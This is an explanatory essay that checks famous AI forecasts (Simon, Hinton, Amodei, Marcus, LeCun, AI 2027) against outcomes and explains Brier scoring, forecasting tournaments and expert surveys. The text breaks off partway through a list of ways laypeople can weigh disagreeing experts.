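A prediction from 1957 shows why the wording matters. The last of four predictions that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made for the next ten years was that most theories in psychology would take the form of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". This was bold, and it proved false. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the prediction without its last six words. In that form it could hardly fail, because almost any theory is a qualitative statement.

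Choosing the test in advance is rarer. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. The scorecard marks three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would change each verdict.

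Many predictions fail at the second step. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that forecasts made ten or more years ahead are often too imprecise to judge.

### The predictions people remember

People remember predictions that failed embarrassingly or succeeded against the odds, and these are a poor sample of all the predictions experts made. AGIRecord, a website whose address includes the words "boys who cried AI", appears to collect only failures. A list of failures can show that experts sometimes get AI badly wrong, but not how often they do.

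Counting only an expert's correct predictions is just as misleading. If 1,000 people each make five predictions with even odds, about 31 will get all five right by luck. Admirers of Daniel Kokotajlo often cite his 2021 scenario, which anticipated chip export controls and models that reason step by step. He also got many things wrong in the scenario, and has acknowledged that AI propaganda turned out less effective than he had feared.

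The remedy is to choose all the predictions before checking any of them, for instance by taking every prediction in one document. The State of AI Report, an annual review, does this with its own forecasts. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those that were partly right. Even a complete record needs interpretation, since forecasters can raise their success rate by making safer predictions.

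The list below contains famous predictions from both sides. It isn't a random sample either, so it can show how predictions fail but not which side is right more often.

### Predictions of rapid progress

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell published a speech Simon had given on 14 November 1957, so their ten-year predictions came due in November 1967. They predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about 30 years late. They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, but people had posed the problem, so even this met only half of the prediction. Their prediction that critics would accept a computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value" is too vague to score because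 it doesn't specify which critics or how many.

*Timeline of AI timelines* records Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. That was wrong in 1985 and is still wrong, if only because machines can't do all the physical work people can.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. By 2021, AI matched radiologists on some narrow tasks, such as reading screening mammograms, but it couldn't do all of their work. The five-year prediction was wrong. The ten-year deadline is this autumn, and the verdict depends on whether "better" means better at reading particular scans or at the whole job.

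Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong however it is interpreted. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. If the country had trained none for ten years, it would now have roughly 10,000 too few. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair account of his claim about what AI would be able to do, but it doesn't justify his advice.

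In March 2025, Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The six months ended on 10 September 2025. In October, Alphabet told investors that AI generated nearly half of its code. If AI wrote only about half the code at one of the world's most advanced software companies, it can't have been writing 90% of all code, so the prediction was wrong as stated. Amodei said that month that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But he hadn't limited it to those companies in March, and outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's figure.

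Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made a more accurate prediction. In his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, he predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. He based this on METR's chart, so the chart's 50% horizon is the natural test. GPT-5's horizon was then 137 minutes, and reaching 480 minutes by the end of June required a doubling about every six months. The prediction came true early. On METR's central estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, and Claude Mythos Preview was well past that by April.

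The verdict would be different if the test were reliable work inside a company, because in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Schrittwieser's wording allows either test, so it matters that his evidence points to one of them.

He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. His evidence was GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work samples from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons. His prediction was therefore right on that test before 2026 began. But GDPval's tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, so the result doesn't show that a model could hold any of those jobs.

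### Predictions of a slowdown

Gary Marcus opened his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* with Hinton's remark about radiologists. He argued that neural networks were unreliable, that making them larger might stop helping, and that AI needed to combine them with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. GPT-4 came out a year later, and time horizons have since grown from minutes to days, so many people consider the essay a famous failure.

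But Marcus gave no date and no measure that would show a wall, so the title is too vague to score. He has replied that he was writing about reliability and reasoning, and that models still make things up. In 2025 he also argued that newer models vindicated him because they use programming tools, which are symbolic. Both points have some merit, but they make his claim nearly impossible to refute, since he can count any remaining error as evidence of a wall and any progress made with tools as evidence for hybrid systems.

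Marcus does better when he gives a date. In March 2024, he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no robust solution to hallucinations and "no massive advance", by which he meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. GPT-5 did not appear that year, and his predictions about prices and hallucinations also held up. "No massive advance" is harder to score, because the first reasoning models arrived in September and, by Epoch AI's measure, progress sped up that year.

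In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the largest AI companies were getting smaller gains than expected from larger models. OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall". Both claims can be true. The reports were right about pre-training. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates, with wide uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, the model Orion became. Readers who concluded that progress as a whole was stalling were wrong, because the best ECI score rose in a straight line throughout this period.

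The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 led to a similar mistake. Landymore describes the launch as disappointing, with marginal benchmark gains over the previous model. He reports that it revived talk that AI progress had hit a wall, until Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith that November. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". That was a reasonable verdict given what OpenAI had led people to expect, but it was wrong as evidence of a slowdown. METR's January figures for o3 and GPT-5 imply a doubling time of about 4.5 months, in line with the recent trend.

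The name GPT-5 probably added to the disappointment. People expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The horizon doubled almost six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but only four fifths of a doubling came after o3, so people had already seen most of the improvement in earlier models.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks advanced AI will need "world models" trained on physical data instead of language alone. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no text explains why an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a vastly larger language model would never learn it. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly, so his prediction was wrong.

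He later gave a mathematical argument. If every token has a chance e of introducing an error that the model can't undo, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

P(right) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.1%, the formula implies that a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. But Ord found that most of Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain in mathematics came from longer answers. The formula fails because models can notice and correct their mistakes.

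LeCun's main prediction is still open until January 2030. At Davos in January 2025, he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. This is a much better prediction than the general claim that language models are a dead end, because others will be able to check whether it failed.

| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
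|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | November 1967 | Late, by about 30 years |
| Simon: machines can do any human work | 1985 | Wrong |
| Hinton: AI does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Wrong for 2021; 2026 depends on the test |
| Hinton: stop training radiologists | – | Wrong |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for code in general |
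| Schrittwieser: models can work for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Right on METR's 50% horizon |
| Schrittwieser: a model matches experts in many industries | End of 2026 | Right on GDPval; open for whole jobs |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Too vague |
| Marcus: no GPT-5, or a disappointing one | End of 2024 | Right |
| Wall reports: gains from larger models are shrinking | None | Right about pre-training, wrong as a sign of a general stall |
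| GPT-5 critics: progress is slowing | None | Wrong on METR's horizon |
| LeCun: language models lose their central role | January 2030 | Open |

### *AI 2027* as a test case

Most of these forecasters made one or two checkable claims, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) contains dozens. It tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain, first in short periods and then month by month.

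For mid-2025, AI 2027 described agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and coding agents that were starting to change programmers' work. In early 2026 of the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain used AI to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would have. In mid-2026, China's government began merging the country's AI research into one effort. By the end of 2026, the stock market had risen 30% in a year, the market for junior programmers was in turmoil, and 10,000 people had protested against AI in Washington. During 2027, AI went from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing people at everything.

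The year in *AI 2027*'s title was the authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, rather than a confident prediction. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. Eli Lifland says on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they tried to depict what was most likely at a high level, but had to fill in many details they considered individually unlikely. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it be read as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If that was right, progress would probably be slower than in the story.

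### How the authors graded it

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. Reaching a predicted level on time counts as 100% of the predicted pace, and making half the predicted progress in that time counts as roughly 50%.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual | Share of predicted pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, from 72% | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | About 19%, by simple division |
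| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly over 100% |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion by October 2025 | 44% |
| METR's 80% horizon | – | – | 104% or 66% |
| AI's speed-up of software research | – | – | 17% |

The horizon has two figures because the team published a chart with an error in it. Actual progress kept up with what their model implied (104%) but was slower than the curve on the chart (66%). The 66% is the correct score for the prediction as originally published, while the 104% is more useful for deciding whether to trust the corrected model.

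The overall figure also depended on the method. Averaging by category gave about 65%, averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The last two were higher because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, and most of those were on pace. The team chose the 65% figure because they considered compute less informative than what AI could do with it.

A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure obscured the most important failure. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the figure for that was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had mainly changed their minds about the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose they had expected the speed-up to rise from 1.2 to 1.5, but it rose from 1.0 to 1.25. The 1.25 is only 0.05 above the assumed start, or 17% of the expected 0.3 rise, but it is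 0.25 above the true start, or 83%. The explanation is plausible, but overestimating the starting point was also an error, and it made the intelligence explosion look closer than it was.

Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were more accurate than its numbers. Agents did struggle to find widespread use, while coding agents took off. But the leading companies were at most two months apart, not three to nine months as in the story.

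In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate in August to 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Revenue had passed the scenario's figures by then. The worst miss was a survey measure of how much AI mattered to the public. China also hadn't merged its AI projects. The update dropped older predictions, including the SWE-bench score, which had been one of the furthest behind. Dropping them makes sense for judging the current pace, but it makes the rise from 65% to 75% weak evidence that the pace had increased.

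The scenario put AGI in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AGI would take 40 months and arrive in August 2028. At 65%, it would take about 46 months and arrive in early 2029. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 when he published, so the scenario has so far been too fast by about as much as he expected.

### Medians that moved later, then earlier

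The authors' forecasts have changed a good deal since then. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median forecasts for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since January 2026, they have also forecast an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

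| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Lifland, Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
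| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to later dates, partly because of corrections to the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts to earlier dates because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed and coding agents had become much more useful.

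The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. With such AI, a company would prefer an all-AI staff to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

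Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. They put that five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Rough arithmetic suggests a lead of only a month or two. In the scenario, algorithms account for about half of all progress, so overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain passes that rate around January 2027, as it goes from doubling to tripling the speed of its algorithmic progress. By either estimate, the measure that had been furthest behind in February was now ahead of the scenario.

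### Is frequent revision a fault?

Critics treat the changing dates as a sign that the forecasts mean little. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) retells a Guardian story from that January, in which Kokotajlo's team had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The team objected that the story compared their old most likely year with a new model's median, and that the model's default settings were Lifland's and not Kokotajlo's. The dates had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. (The same article quotes Marcus calling *AI 2027* a work of fiction, which is true of its format and doesn't settle whether its numbers are any good.)

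Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but it is a warning sign if other people can predict the revisions. Someone who expects to give a later date next year should give it now, so over time the changes should go in both directions. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. If each change were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would still go the same way one time in eight. A median also moves later as time passes without the predicted event happening. Since then, his forecasts have moved earlier three times, so there is little sign of a consistent bias.

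The size of the changes is more worrying. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Either something very unlikely happened, the model was too confident, or METR's estimate is too high. The team suspects the model and lists ways it might be wrong. The revision relies heavily on a report whose most important evidence Anthropic removed, and it came eight days before OpenAI published richer data that led, in Mother Jones's words, to "a much more modest conclusion". How the team weighs OpenAI's figures in its next update will show whether it moves its dates later as readily as it moves them earlier.

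Forecasters who revise often get an unfair advantage if people score only their most accurate forecast. If AGI arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast will look excellent and the one from January 2026 poor. If it arrives in 2031, the reverse will be true. A fair record has to count both. It should also note that since August, the team's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a long pause wouldn't count against them.

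### Which kinds of prediction fail

Predictions about jobs and institutions have done worse than predictions about what AI can do. Hinton was too early about AI reading scans, and hospitals needed more radiologists even as the software improved. *AI 2027* was roughly right about coding agents and wrong about China's government. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by HotNews.ro, expects enormous real-world inertia to delay changes to jobs and institutions. Revenue is an important exception, since it grew faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. Companies can buy AI quickly without reorganising their work around it.

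Forecasters who expect rapid progress tend to give dates, so their failures are easy to see. Forecasters who expect a slowdown more often give no date, which makes their predictions hard to score as right or wrong. Muehlhauser (2016) discusses the common view that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped and that people should therefore discount forecasts about it. The list above supports some discount for claims like Simon's, but we can't tell from it how large the discount should be, because nobody kept an equally careful list of predicted barriers to progress that never appeared.

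Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage avoided this problem in a bet they made in December 2024. They agreed on ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Judges will decide any disputes.

Anthropic's forecast is less clear. The company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that some of the company's statements imply a probability above 50%, but the figure is unclear. He expects the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. He forecasts that by early 2027 AI will complete more than half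 of the tasks that would take an engineer at an AI company a full day.

| Still open | Deadline | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners | Early 2027 | AI does original work at that level in most fields, not only mathematics |
| Greenblatt: over half of full-day engineering tasks | Early 2027 | Success rates by task length, like those OpenAI publishes |
| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027, if nobody slows development | A leading company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers |
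| Brundage against Marcus: eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | The judges' decision |
| LeCun: language models lose their central role | January 2030 | The leading AI systems use something else at their core |

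## Score the surveys and forecasting panels

To score a named expert, you have to decide afterwards what their words meant and which statements to count. A forecasting panel leaves much less room for interpretation and selection, because the organisers set the question, the deadline and the rule for settling it in advance, the participants give probabilities, and every answer stays on record.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess older predictions that had none of this. They collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Some of those gave a year with a 50% chance, some gave a range, and some gave only a phrase such as "within thirty years". Armstrong reduced each to one date, usually the stated year or the middle of the range.

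The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. Of 62 expert dates, 21 (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead of the prediction. So did 13 of the 33 dates from journalists and other non-experts (39%), and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts were any better at this than anyone else. (They did clear the experts of another charge, that they predict AI just in time to save their own lives. Only 12 of 55 dates came within five years of the predictor's expected death.)

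Similar dates don't prove similar accuracy, though, because most of the deadlines hadn't passed. A single date also hides how sure the person was.

### The Brier score

The Brier score takes stated confidence into account. It is the squared gap between a probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

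In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% of an earlier geopolitical tournament. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Their scores are

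- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
- experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are very poor, but one bad score doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. Events with a true chance of 2.3% happen about once in 43 tries, so scores are informative only when averaged over many questions.

Over many questions, squaring the gap rewards forecasters for giving the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 50% or 90% can expect a worse score of 0.25. But squaring can also give similar scores to forecasts that differ by a large ratio. The experts gave Olympiad gold almost four times the probability that superforecasters did, yet their scores differ by only 0.12.

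### Benchmark questions

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group created the MATH benchmark of competition problems, started a forecasting contest in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four summers. His *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

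| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2, video clips | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, images altered to fool a model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results on MATH and MMLU were far outside what the forecasters thought likely. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which explains part of the failure. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50% by 2026, and the score passed 50% in 2022.

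The size of the miss on MATH depended on chance timing. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

The Institute's tournament had similar results. Its review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Four were about AI benchmarks or the Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the Brier score if each result counts as a yes-or-no event.

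| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

The superforecasters erred partly because they weren't following the news. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), their first-round forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the top score on MATH would pass 55% in 2024, because they had missed Minerva. They raised their forecasts in the later round.

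In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel of AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so they gave their answers some thought. They still underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

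The forecast was too low, but the miss is much less dramatic than the percentages suggest, even though they look like five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the forecast implied two. A model with a one-in-five chance on each problem would get five or more right about one time in six.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are more informative. When the panel's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about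 seven months, so the experts had in effect extended METR's old long-run trend, the slower of its two.

They also expected a sharp slowdown after that. At the same seven-month pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert said 2030 and superforecasters said 2028. An expert may have good reasons to expect slower growth from 2027, as Ord does, but this forecast already depends on a slowdown.

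### Panels don't always guess low

Panels have sometimes overestimated progress, although these misses have led some people to treat every panel forecast as a lower bound. Hypermind's forecasters expected image recognition under attack to improve faster than it did. Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023, slightly overestimating the MATH score, which reached 69.6%, and underestimating the MMLU score. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, did about as well as he did or slightly better.

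The tournament's participants were far too optimistic about some other technologies, so their errors on AI don't come from a general habit of underrating new technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Dates for general AI have moved in both directions too. On Metaculus, the community's date for "weakly general AI" moved later during 2025 and 2026, even as models kept improving. The question requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on two written tests, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. AI companies have little reason to put one system through all of these, which may be one reason the date moved. A later date can therefore mean that forecasters expect slower progress, or only that they expect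 nobody to run the tests soon.

### Economic questions

Panels that underestimate benchmark scores may still be right about the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) treated the two subjects separately. The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026.

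Participants first gave probabilities for three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists on average gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid one 12.6%.

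Participants then forecast American economic growth, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true. These are the median forecasts of annual growth over the five years leading up to each date:

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
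| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even economists who assume that AI will outdo people at most tasks by 2030 expect growth only about one percentage point higher than otherwise. They cite slow adoption, infrastructure shortages and the way earlier technologies spread. Suppose they have underestimated AI, and this rapid scenario is twice as likely as they think (28% instead of 14%). Their growth forecast for 2050 would then rise by less than 0.2 points, if we treat their medians as averages. Correcting for the misses on benchmarks therefore barely changes their economic forecast.

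Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how fast AI will improve. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts lies between the scenarios. The rest remains once the scenario is fixed, so knowing which scenario came true would settle very little. For example, economists' typical range for growth in 2050 under rapid AI runs from 1% to 7%.

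The 5.2% figure probably understates the disagreement about AI, because the scenarios stop at 2030 and the economic forecasts run to 2050. Two economists can agree on the slow scenario for 2030 while one expects superhuman AI in 2035 and the other expects it never to arrive. Their different growth forecasts would then count as disagreement about economics. Another concern is that only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited were in the sample.

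The dates these forecasts cover haven't arrived, so nobody can yet say whether the forecasts are too low. Revenue at AI companies has grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted, which suggests they might be. But software releases have risen little compared with coding, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion.

### How wording moves the date by decades

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors of AI papers since 2016, asking nearly the same questions each time. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the researchers invited to that round replied, and that the analysis included 1,580 of them. Each date below is the year by which the researchers gave the event a 50%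 chance of happening.

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date in the middle column, for what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The most recent medians fall within the range of 16 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala consider suspicious. But the distance has shrunk much faster than time has passed, and it would have stayed constant if forecasters were just repeating "in about twenty years" out of habit.

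The gap between the two columns is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also take over every occupation. The second date shouldn't be later than the first, yet in the 2024 survey it is 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later dates partly to the time companies need to put the machines to work. Some respondents may have included that time, but the question asked when automation would be possible. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear and that the different definitions and wording may contribute. Anyone who quotes 2042 as "what researchers expect" should explain why they prefer it to 2098.

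Definitions of AGI have a similar effect. In the Institute's 2026 survey, AGI meant AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such AI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, which puts the middle answer three to five years away. "A wide range of tasks" is a far lower standard than "every occupation", but wording can't explain all of the gap of about twenty years, because the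 samples also differ and the Cybernews poll is small.

The Institute's 2050 date is also conditional, which people tend to overlook. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 50% chance that this will happen by 2050 if it happens before 2100. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. The experts' later dates suggest that the unconditional chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

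### Four misses from one surge

The 2022 tournament suggests, but doesn't establish, that AI experts forecast AI better than superforecasters do. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for Olympiad gold. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

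But the four outcomes weren't independent. All of them came from the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who expected that improvement would have done well on all four. If they count as one event, the evidence favours the experts by only between two to one and four to one, which is hardly enough to rank two groups of forecasters. Steinhardt gives the same warning about his own good results in 2023, which rest on two benchmarks.

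Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants did no better than simple rules that extended the current trend or even assumed no change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to people's beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't use it to decide whose view of the distant future to trust.

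Forecasters are better tested on outcomes that can change independently than on more questions about language models' test scores, most of which would rise or stall together. The Institute's panel has begun to collect such forecasts. For example, the median expert expects beginners to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040, and the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. A forecaster who is simply enthusiastic about AI could predict data centre capacity correctly and still be wrong about hiring.

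## Weigh the experts who still disagree

A panel's median doesn't show why its members differ. By November 2026, some well-informed people were concluding that an intelligence explosion would begin within a year, while others with the same public data saw no sign of one. Few readers can repeat the research. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson can still have good reasons to trust one expert more than another.

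### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman's difficulty is that experts mostly argue from statements that only experts can check. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use instead:

1. **Arguments.** Laypeople can sometimes check an argument for themselves. If they can't, they can watch the debate. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who answers none. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, because people can train for them.
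2. **Agreement.** Other experts may side with one of the two.
3. **Appraisals.** Degrees, prizes and jobs show what other experts think of someone's competence.
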